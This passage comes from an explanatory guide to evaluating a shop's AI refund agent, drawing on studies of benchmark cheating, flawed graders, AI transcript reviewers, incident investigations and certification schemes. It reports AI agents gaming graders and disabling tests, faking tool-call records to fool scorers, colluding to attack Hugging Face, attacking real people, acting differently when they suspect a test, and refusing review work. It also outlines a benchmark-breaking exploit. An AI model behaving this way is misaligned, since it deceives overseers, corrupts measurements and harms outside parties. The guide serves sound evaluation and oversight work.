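The rates are much less useful for predicting losses, even when they are zero. No attack worked in Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios with full safeguards, but by the previous section's calculation for zero failures, the success rate in similar scenarios could still be almost 3%. The calculation also assumes that attackers keep using similar attacks, but they have a strong incentive to try different ones.

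To estimate the possible damage, the shop has to look at the limits that hold even when the model has been fooled. One is the $200 cap, but it applies to each refund separately. A hijacked agent could issue fifty $200 refunds before anyone noticed, so the assessor should also check whether the payment service limits the daily total.

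## Checking the tests: transcripts, graders and cheating

A flawed test can give a misleading score. In a question-and-answer benchmark, the model can only write an answer, but an agent may use its tools to look up the solution or change something the grader reads. Faulty tools can also cause a good agent to fail or a bad one to pass.

If the assessor left a spreadsheet of expected refunds in the folder that holds the shop's returns policy, the refund agent could copy the right amount every time without understanding a single complaint. The agent would also fail tasks it had handled correctly if the test copy of the refund tool crashed whenever an amount included cents. The pass rate would look normal in both cases, so the assessor would have to read the transcripts to discover either problem.

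### What CAISI found in its own tests

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of searching its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman count a solution as cheating, whatever the model intended, if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. Such solutions also make models that follow the spirit of the instructions look worse by comparison.

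CAISI sorts the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

| Test | What some agents did | Category | Share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles with a hidden string to find) | Searched the web for published solutions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
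| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the software, with the bug already fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check so that the tests would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on vulnerable servers) | Overloaded the server instead of using the specified vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, because CAISI may have missed some cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. For example, o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, or 1% of the model's 498 attempts.

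Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. A failed guess doesn't inflate the score, but the shop would still want to know whether its refund agent guesses order numbers.

Cheating can also substantially inflate a score. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks and their answers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the change history of the project it was working on.

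### How CAISI searched, and what it changed

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the process:

1. CAISI writes a list of the kinds of cheating to look for in each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Three models each receive the list, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution.
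3. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. CAISI averages the confidence scores and keeps detections that reach at least 5.

People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with overly suspicious reviewers and reduce false alarms later. The reviewers also became much more reliable once they knew the intended solution, because without it they had flagged legitimate ways of solving the puzzles.

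CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its security tests, agents can install software packages and visit approved websites. CAISI also recommends removing files that reveal solutions, protecting the files used for grading, and adding checks the agent doesn't know about.

Some of CAISI's instructions were unclear. The CVE-Bench prompt left out the requirement that the agent use the specified vulnerability, and it banned looking up "any additional information", although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the software's source code. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI advises testers to enforce the rules by discarding attempts that break them or failing those attempts automatically.

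Restrictions can make a test less realistic, however. The refund agent needs to search the shop's documents in production, so the assessor should stop it from finding the spreadsheet by moving the file rather than disabling the search.

CAISI also wants testers to share transcripts and settings. It had to read other testers' published transcripts to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access. When somebody discovered that agents could look up fixes in a project's history, the public transcripts let other people check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

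### Asking the agent whether it cheated

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't work reliably. An AI monitor checked transcripts from the institute's cybersecurity tests for actions that were outside the task's scope or against its rules.

All five models tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). These rates are higher than CAISI's partly because they include failed attempts to cheat, so they don't show that cheating has become more common. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge the published results include no successful cheating.

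When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a prohibited action as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Assessors therefore have to look at the tool calls.

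In one case, the institute had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The case shows that a broken test can lead to behaviour that a working one might not.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no such trend and suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more. CAISI describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. Impossible tasks leave an agent no honest way to pass, so the two results may not conflict.

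### Failures that have nothing to do with ability

An earlier UK AISI study looked for problems that can make an agent seem worse than it is. It covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 security tasks ten times. The researchers read some of the failed attempts, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and used keyword searches and another model to look for particular behaviour.

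About 30% of one model's transcripts were suspiciously long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually sent this refusal through the tool for submitting answers, so the test marked it wrong and let the model continue. The model used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

The pass rate counted these refusals as failures. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted. A refund agent that refuses to discuss a broken kitchen knife would have a similar problem, which the vendor could fix fairly easily once somebody noticed.

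Using AI to check 90 long transcripts for a single kind of statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts for ten kinds would cost roughly £21,000, though probably less in practice because many of them were shorter.

### Benchmarks that pass the wrong agent

Most of the cheating above happened in coding and security tests, where agents can run programs. The refund agent has only a few narrow tools, so it has fewer ways to cheat. Faulty graders and tools are probably a bigger concern for the shop, and researchers have found them in customer-service benchmarks too.

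*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. A test has task validity when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when a pass means that the agent really succeeded. The checklist also covers how testers report their results.

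Of the ten popular benchmarks examined, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. On these tasks, the grader passed an attempt if the database stayed the same, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% overall, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

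The refund test could have the same flaw. If 40% of its cases are invalid claims, an agent that never replies would score 40% on an outcome check. The assessor can prevent this by requiring the agent to look up the order and explain the refusal to the customer, and by reporting valid and invalid claims separately.

Faults in a test can also lower a score. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section had broken because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that the broken tasks lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

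Wang and colleagues went further and tried to get perfect scores without doing any tasks. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study a benchmark's scoring, search for eight types of flaw, and build an attack. The attack can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and produced a working attack on each benchmark. Nine of the attacks scored close to 100%. The attack on SWE-bench Verified needed only a nine-line file, which the testing software loads automatically and which changes every result to a pass. This works because the tests run in the same environment as the code the agent submitted.

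One round of repairs to the benchmarks stopped nearly all the original attacks, but when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, the share of tasks it could attack had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them. The other benchmarks mostly needed a redesign, for example to separate the agent from the grader.

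BenchJack searched for flaws, so its results don't show how often an ordinary agent would exploit them. CAISI measured that rate at well under 1% on SWE-bench Verified. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further attack. Even so, the refund test's grader should read the payment records through an account the agent can't use, since this takes little effort and removes the most damaging type of flaw.

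### Tools that don't do what they report

An outcome check relies on the test's tools to record what the agent did. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined 34 tools in four benchmarks. For most tools, they wrote down the tool's described behavior, copied the test data, called the tool, and compared the data before and after. They found seven faulty tools and one problem with a grader.

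The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to add something to a record, the tool returns a message that the request "executed successfully" but leaves the record unchanged. The MedAgentBench paper explains this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it, and the grader treats the success message as evidence. The score therefore measures only whether the agent sent the right request, not whether any record changed.

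In τ²-bench's telecom section, a tool that adds mobile data is supposed to reject suspended phone lines, but somebody had disabled the check. The researchers built 1,120 attempts in which the agent added data to a customer's suspended line. The grader passed every attempt before the researchers repaired the tool and failed every attempt afterward.

None of the benchmark's own solutions that the researchers replayed triggered this fault, and they don't know how often agents trigger it. The automatic checker also missed most of the faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted to test it. The team had found nearly all the real faults by reading the code.

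Repeated runs wouldn't reveal a fault in a test tool, because the fault is there every time. If the test refund tool accepts a second refund on the same order while the shop's real tool would reject it, the agent could pass the test 200 times. The assessor should call each tool directly before testing the agent, to check that it makes the changes it should and rejects the requests it should.

### Whether the pass depended on a leaked answer

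Finding the spreadsheet in a transcript doesn't establish whether it affected the result. The agent may have opened it after working out the refund, or might have got the refund right without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call this question "success provenance" and propose an experiment to answer it.

Three models each answered 135 questions under three conditions. The questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, and the models could search a set of documents. In the first condition, the set contained only the normal documents. In the second, the researchers added a document containing the correct answer. In the third, they added a document of the same form with a wrong answer as a control, because any extra document might change how a model behaves.

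| Model | Normal documents | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Success was 19 to 26 points higher when the planted document gave the correct answer than when it gave the wrong one, so the models were relying on that document. The larger Qwen model scored 5 points higher than the smaller one with the normal documents, but this real difference disappeared when both could find the leaked answer.

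Luo and Peng also tried to detect the leak by looking for a single document that matched both the question and the model's answer. This worked well until they split the answer between two documents. The leak still affected the results, but the affected attempts now tended to get lower suspicion scores than honest ones. A reviewer who looks only for a single file containing the solution could also miss a leak split across files.

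The study doesn't show how common such leaks are, because the models were small, the questions came from one dataset, and the researchers planted the answers themselves. An assessor could still use the method by listing the $64 kettle at $90 in the spreadsheet. If the agent then refunds $90, it is copying the spreadsheet.

### How reliable AI reviewers are

If a model reads the transcripts, someone has to measure how often it is wrong. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled.

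With the threshold set so that reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of clean transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98%. The sandbagging result is harder to apply to real cases, because METR had typically told a model to sabotage the task and then removed those instructions from its reasoning.

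Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson kept METR's original prompt so that the results would be comparable, and suspect that a different one would have worked. An assessor should make sure that a refusal isn't reported as "no problems found".

A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose an assessor has 10,000 transcripts and the agent cheated in 1% of them:

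- The reviewer catches 98 of the 100 cheating attempts.
- It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495.
- Of the 593 flagged transcripts, only about one in six contains cheating.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are poorly suited to catching every case but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second part of this holds only if the assessor knows the false-alarm rate accurately. The usual correction is:

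Estimated cheating rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this is (5.93% − 5%) ÷ (98% − 5%), or 1%. But if the false-alarm rate on this agent's transcripts is 4% rather than 5%, the same 593 flags would give a cheating rate of about 2%, twice the first estimate.

People can solve part of this problem by reading all 593 flagged transcripts and removing the false alarms. To look for missed cases, they also need to read a random sample of the other 9,407. If they read 300 and find no cheating, the rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be about 1%, or up to 94 missed cases. This estimate is much weaker than a guarantee, but it is based on transcripts from the agent the shop is buying, not on METR's.

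Human labels also help improve the reviewer. CAISI stored them to test each new version, and looked closely at transcripts on which its reviewers disagreed, because these often exposed an unclear rule. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and others on how to build and validate such tools. The paper's examples use Inspect Scout, free software for this purpose.

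The test cases for a reviewer must include plenty of clean transcripts, because a reviewer tested only on bad ones could score perfectly by flagging everything. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem in a different task, in which models were trained to question other models and look for hidden bad behaviour. With simple rewards for finding something, these auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers had to add harmless models to the training to keep false alarms low.

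The opposite error is possible too. METR noticed in an incident investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

### What should accompany the pass rate

Suppose the assessor reports that the refund agent passed 188 of 200 tests, or 94%. Reviewers then read the transcripts and find that eight passes relied on the spreadsheet and three failures came from the crashing refund tool. Leaving out the three broken tests and counting the eight passes as failures gives 180 of 197, or 91%.

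That is only a rough correction, because the agent might have solved some of the eight honestly. The assessor should remove the spreadsheet, repair the tool and run the tests again. The review has to cover passes as well as failures, because looking for unfair failures alone can only raise the score.

The assessor can check the grader cheaply by running a few scripted attempts with known results:

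| Scripted attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Handles a valid claim exactly as the policy requires | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail |
| Tells the customer the refund is on its way but never calls the refund tool | Fail |
| Pays the right refund twice | Fail |

If the grader gets any of these wrong, its pass rate for the real agent can't be trusted either.

UK AISI recommends publishing the results of such checks alongside the scores. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does much of this. A separate agent calculates the scores on data the tested agent can't reach. An AI auditor inspects every trajectory, and the researchers compared the auditor with human judgement. The paper also goes through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and lists what is missing, mainly a comparison with human researchers.

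For the refund agent, the assessor should report how many transcripts people read and how they chose them, how often the AI reviewer was wrong on transcripts people had labelled, and which attempts the assessor discarded and why. Without these details, readers know only that the grader passed 94% of attempts, which is weaker evidence than it seems of how often the agent handles refunds properly.

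## Records from real use: logs and incident investigations

Once the shop switches on the refund agent, the agent produces records of real work. An assessor can read these records in addition to running tests.

### What real use adds and what it hides

Real customers send requests that assessors might not think to write. The agent also works with its real permissions, so its log shows which payments the payment service actually allows.

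Real use also gives rare failures more chances to happen. Suppose the agent pays the wrong person once in every 10,000 requests. A set of 200 tests has a 2% chance of including that failure. The shop gets 10,000 requests a month, so the chance of at least one such payment in three months is 95%.

Someone still has to notice the errors in the records. If staff review a random 2% of the records from those three months, they have about a 6% chance of seeing any of the wrong payments. Complaints will reveal some of the errors they miss, but a customer who received $200 by mistake probably won't report it, and a customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out.

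A vendor's claim of "no incidents" is only as reliable as its method of detecting them. AIUC wants incident reports to include how the problem was detected, how long detection took, the source of the failure, the consequences, the control that limited the loss, and the fix. It also wants companies to record near misses in the same way.

The time it takes to stop the agent also matters. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours after that, long enough for a refund agent to make many payments.

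Real use also lacks controlled conditions. If refund errors fall in February, the vendor's new prompt may be responsible, or there may be fewer returns after Christmas. In a test environment, the assessor can send the same requests to the old and new prompts and compare the results. The two kinds of evidence work well together because the assessor can take a failure from the log, rebuild it in the test environment and find out what causes it.

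### What an execution record should hold

An execution record is a log of what an agent did. The table illustrates AIUC's list of what such a record contains, using an invented case in which a customer wants a $260 refund for a broken blender.

| What to record | The blender case |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The customer's email and the agent's replies |
| Retrieved content | The returns policy and the order |
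| Tool calls, with their details and results | A request to refund $260, and the payment service's refusal |
| Identities and permissions used | The agent's own account, with its $200 limit |
| Results of policy checks | Blocked because the amount was over the limit |
| Human approvals, overrides and exceptions | A named supervisor approved the claim |
| Actions and their consequences | One payment of $260 from the supervisor's account |

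The record should also give the versions of the model and prompt, or the assessor won't know which agent made the request.

With these records, an auditor can reconstruct the case without asking the agent for an explanation. The auditor can also compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If the log has 300 refunds and the payment company's statement has 301, the log is incomplete.

### Whether to trust the agent's written reasoning

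Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In its consultation report, the FSB suggested logging this reasoning, including each time an agent makes an autonomous decision. AIUC objected, citing the report's annex, which acknowledges that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it actually took. Word-for-word records of the reasoning can therefore give auditors false assurance, and storing them may create privacy and legal problems. AIUC would allow summaries of the reasoning as a supplement, but only as "unverified explanations".

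Some test results in earlier sections support AIUC's position. One agent wrote that it must keep a customer's risk flag secret, then told the customer about it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in most of its cheating cases.

The problem may also be growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that help people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

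Investigators have still learned a great deal from agents' written reasoning. Rein, who works at METR, writes that agents in recent incidents left significant evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made their misbehaviour much easier to notice. A log might show that the refund agent paid $64 to the wrong customer. The reasoning might show that it noticed the names didn't match and paid anyway, which is a different problem from overlooking the mismatch.

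AIUC's evidence is a good reason not to accept an agent's reasoning as proof, but Rein's supports keeping it as a source of leads. An auditor can treat admissions and reassurances differently. Someone should investigate if the agent writes that it is skipping the identity check, but if it writes that it has confirmed the customer's identity, the auditor should look for the tool call.

Tool-call records can be false as well, as an investigation in August 2026 found.

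### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI investigated the incident itself, and outside advisers checked its key findings. It also gave access to two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher contracted by METR.

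For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning.

The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and a range of dates. The questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the planned fixes.

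At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

To check whether this was enough, Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 of the messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages and contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. An assessor could do the same for the refund agent by picking 100 payments at random from the payment company's statement and looking for each one in the log.

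The investigators reached these main conclusions:

- About 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seemed to want information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.
- They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.
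- Some agents faked entries in their own transcripts.

The last finding matters most to an auditor. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. All the faked calls the investigators found were small experiments. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked.

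In that transcript, the reasoning was accurate but the record of tool calls was false. This weakens the case for relying on tool calls alone, though AIUC asked for records that people can verify, which rules out a log that the agent can alter. Rein wants companies to treat the systems that record an agent's actions as critical to security, and to treat the agent's own transcripts as untrusted input.

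### Doubts about the AI readers

Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI readers, whose general reliability the previous section discussed. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment.

The readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain, but they say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

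Another problem was that all of the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. An assessor who uses AI to read the refund agent's logs could at least choose a different model from the one that runs the agent.

OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An assessor who depends on a vendor for access and future work is likely to feel similar pressure, whether or not the report mentions it.

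### More audits, better hiding

A company that finds faked records might check its agents more often. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examined this idea in an October 2026 working paper, summarised in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026). In their mathematical model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can break the rules and put effort into hiding the violation.

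More frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules have more reason to hide what they did. If audits start to catch fewer violations, the agents may be behaving better or hiding more.

Even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions the provider will check, and the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. If an agent can easily erase all the evidence, larger penalties alone don't guarantee detection.

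Gans and Holden didn't test this theory on working agents, and a refund agent may not respond to the chance of an audit. But moving the log where the agent can't change it takes little effort, and it helps even if the agent never tries to hide anything, because a software fault can also erase records. The shop can have the payment service keep its own log, under an account that the agent can't use.

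Gans and Holden also consider tasks that an agent can't solve. An agent that gets credit only for finishing may favour breaking the rules over stopping, so they suggest giving credit for recognising that the task can't be done safely. Their suggestion fits the Hugging Face incident, in which many of the agents had impossible tasks. The shop could likewise count a justified escalation as a success.

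### Assessing models from a developer's internal records

The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so tests of OpenAI's released models couldn't have revealed the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outside evaluators need the same access as a company's employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it would benefit if this argument were accepted.

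In July 2026, METR outlined what outside investigators should try to find out after an AI agent misbehaves, what access they might need, and how they should share the results. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough incident investigation needs complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts.

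METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying publishing it could help competitors.

Under the approach to transparency it published in October, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, though they can't check the conclusions themselves.

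Two weeks earlier, METR staff published a review based on much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but that offers little reassurance because the reviewers never saw the underlying records. Both documents are outside assessments of Anthropic by METR, so a buyer can't judge an assessment's strength from the organizations named on it.

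### When the model suspects a test

Test results can conflict with records from real use because a model may behave differently when it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend, in 96% of cases.

Anthropic's own figure is lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that suspicion of being tested appeared to influence something the model did, which is a stricter standard than the model considering that it might be in a test. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication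 of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the first sentence of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and used a much more obvious clue than most tests would contain. But if the refund agent reacted the same way, customers would get a worse agent than the one the assessor tested.

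Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

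UK AISI had a similar incident in July, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that its targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

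Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

### Using sandbox results

Evaluation awareness may raise or lower a sandbox score, so an assessor can't simply adjust the score for it. Good behaviour in a sandbox is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, but bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

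The assessor can repeat some of the refund tests with an added sentence stating that the agent is being tested. If the agent's behaviour changes, the original results may also depend on whether it had identified them as tests. Unchanged behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have already identified the original tests.

Building tests from real requests should make them harder for a model to recognise as tests. In an earlier UK AISI study, three Claude models couldn't reliably tell real deployment tasks from copies run in the institute's test software, although they could sometimes recognise scenarios designed to test safety. Those models were Opus 4.5 and older, so newer ones may be better at telling the difference. For the refund agent, the assessor could use old customer emails with the personal details changed, then compare the agent's failure rate on them with its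 failure rate on similar requests in the shop's log.

The incidents also show that telling an agent it is in a simulation doesn't make the test safe. Before the first run, the assessor should try to reach an outside website from the test environment, send an email to an outside address, and make a payment with the agent's login. All three should fail. During the run, somebody needs to watch the network traffic and be able to stop the agent.

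The refund agent's email tool needs particular care during testing. If it can send real email and the test database is a copy of the shop's customer records, a successful hijacking in the test also causes a real data breach.

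## Certification: how an audit combines tests with document review

An auditor can use tests and logs to see what a shop's refund agent does, but has to read policies and contracts and talk to staff to learn how long the vendor keeps customers' emails or who may switch the agent off outside business hours. A certificate for an agent is usually based on both kinds of work, and the shop can't tell from the certificate alone which of the vendor's safeguards anyone tried to break.

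### Four kinds of evidence for one limit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a refund agent can pay out more than $200 on a claim. The vendor could supply a policy, a software setting and a log, and an outside tester could try to get around the limit.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that larger claims go to a person | The vendor has decided on a limit | Nobody built it into the software |
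| The payment service's settings | The limit existed when the auditor looked | The agent has a second tool that bypasses it |
| A log of refused payments | The limit stopped some real requests | No customer has yet tried to split a claim in two |
| An outside test | The limit held against the tester's attempts | The tester missed a way around it |

The policy and settings show only that a control exists. The log covers only the requests customers have made, whereas a tester can deliberately make difficult ones.

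The tester needs the documents too, because without a full list of the agent's tools, nobody would think to try the second one. Some questions can't be tested at all. For example, if the vendor promises that its model supplier won't train on the shop's emails, the auditor can read the contract but can't learn much by questioning the agent.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

The vendor may offer the shop a SOC 2 report. Under SOC 2, a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an accounting firm reports on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The auditor looks at, for example, who can log in and how the company approves software changes. A Type I report covers the design of these controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

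A SOC 2 auditor runs tests, such as picking 25 past changes to the refund software and checking that a manager approved each one. These test the vendor's staff and procedures, not how the agent responds to an email with hidden instructions. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes that SOC 2's scope leaves out agent-specific risks such as prompt injection.

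ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the subject because it is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation governs its AI. A certifier might check that the vendor assesses the risks of a new agent before launch and has put somebody in charge of them. The vendor could do all this well and still sell an agent that follows instructions planted in the text it reads. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether an agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba gains if buyers ask for both, but its point follows from what the standard covers.

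These reports still have some value for the shop, because a vendor with no procedure for approving a new prompt is more likely to release a bad one after testing ends.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 applies to an individual agent rather than to the company. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its response to the FSB, has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Some requirements won't matter for every agent. For instance, the one on secure patterns in generated code has little to do with an agent that handles refunds.

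Most of the 51 requirements concern safeguards, policies and records. Six call for outsiders to test the agent at least every three months. The table's last column gives invented examples for the refund agent.

| Requirement | What outsiders test for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to hijacking, jailbreaks and other attacks | A complaint contains a hidden instruction to email out another customer's orders |
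| C010 | Harmful output, such as angry replies, bias or deception | A customer insults the agent for ten messages |
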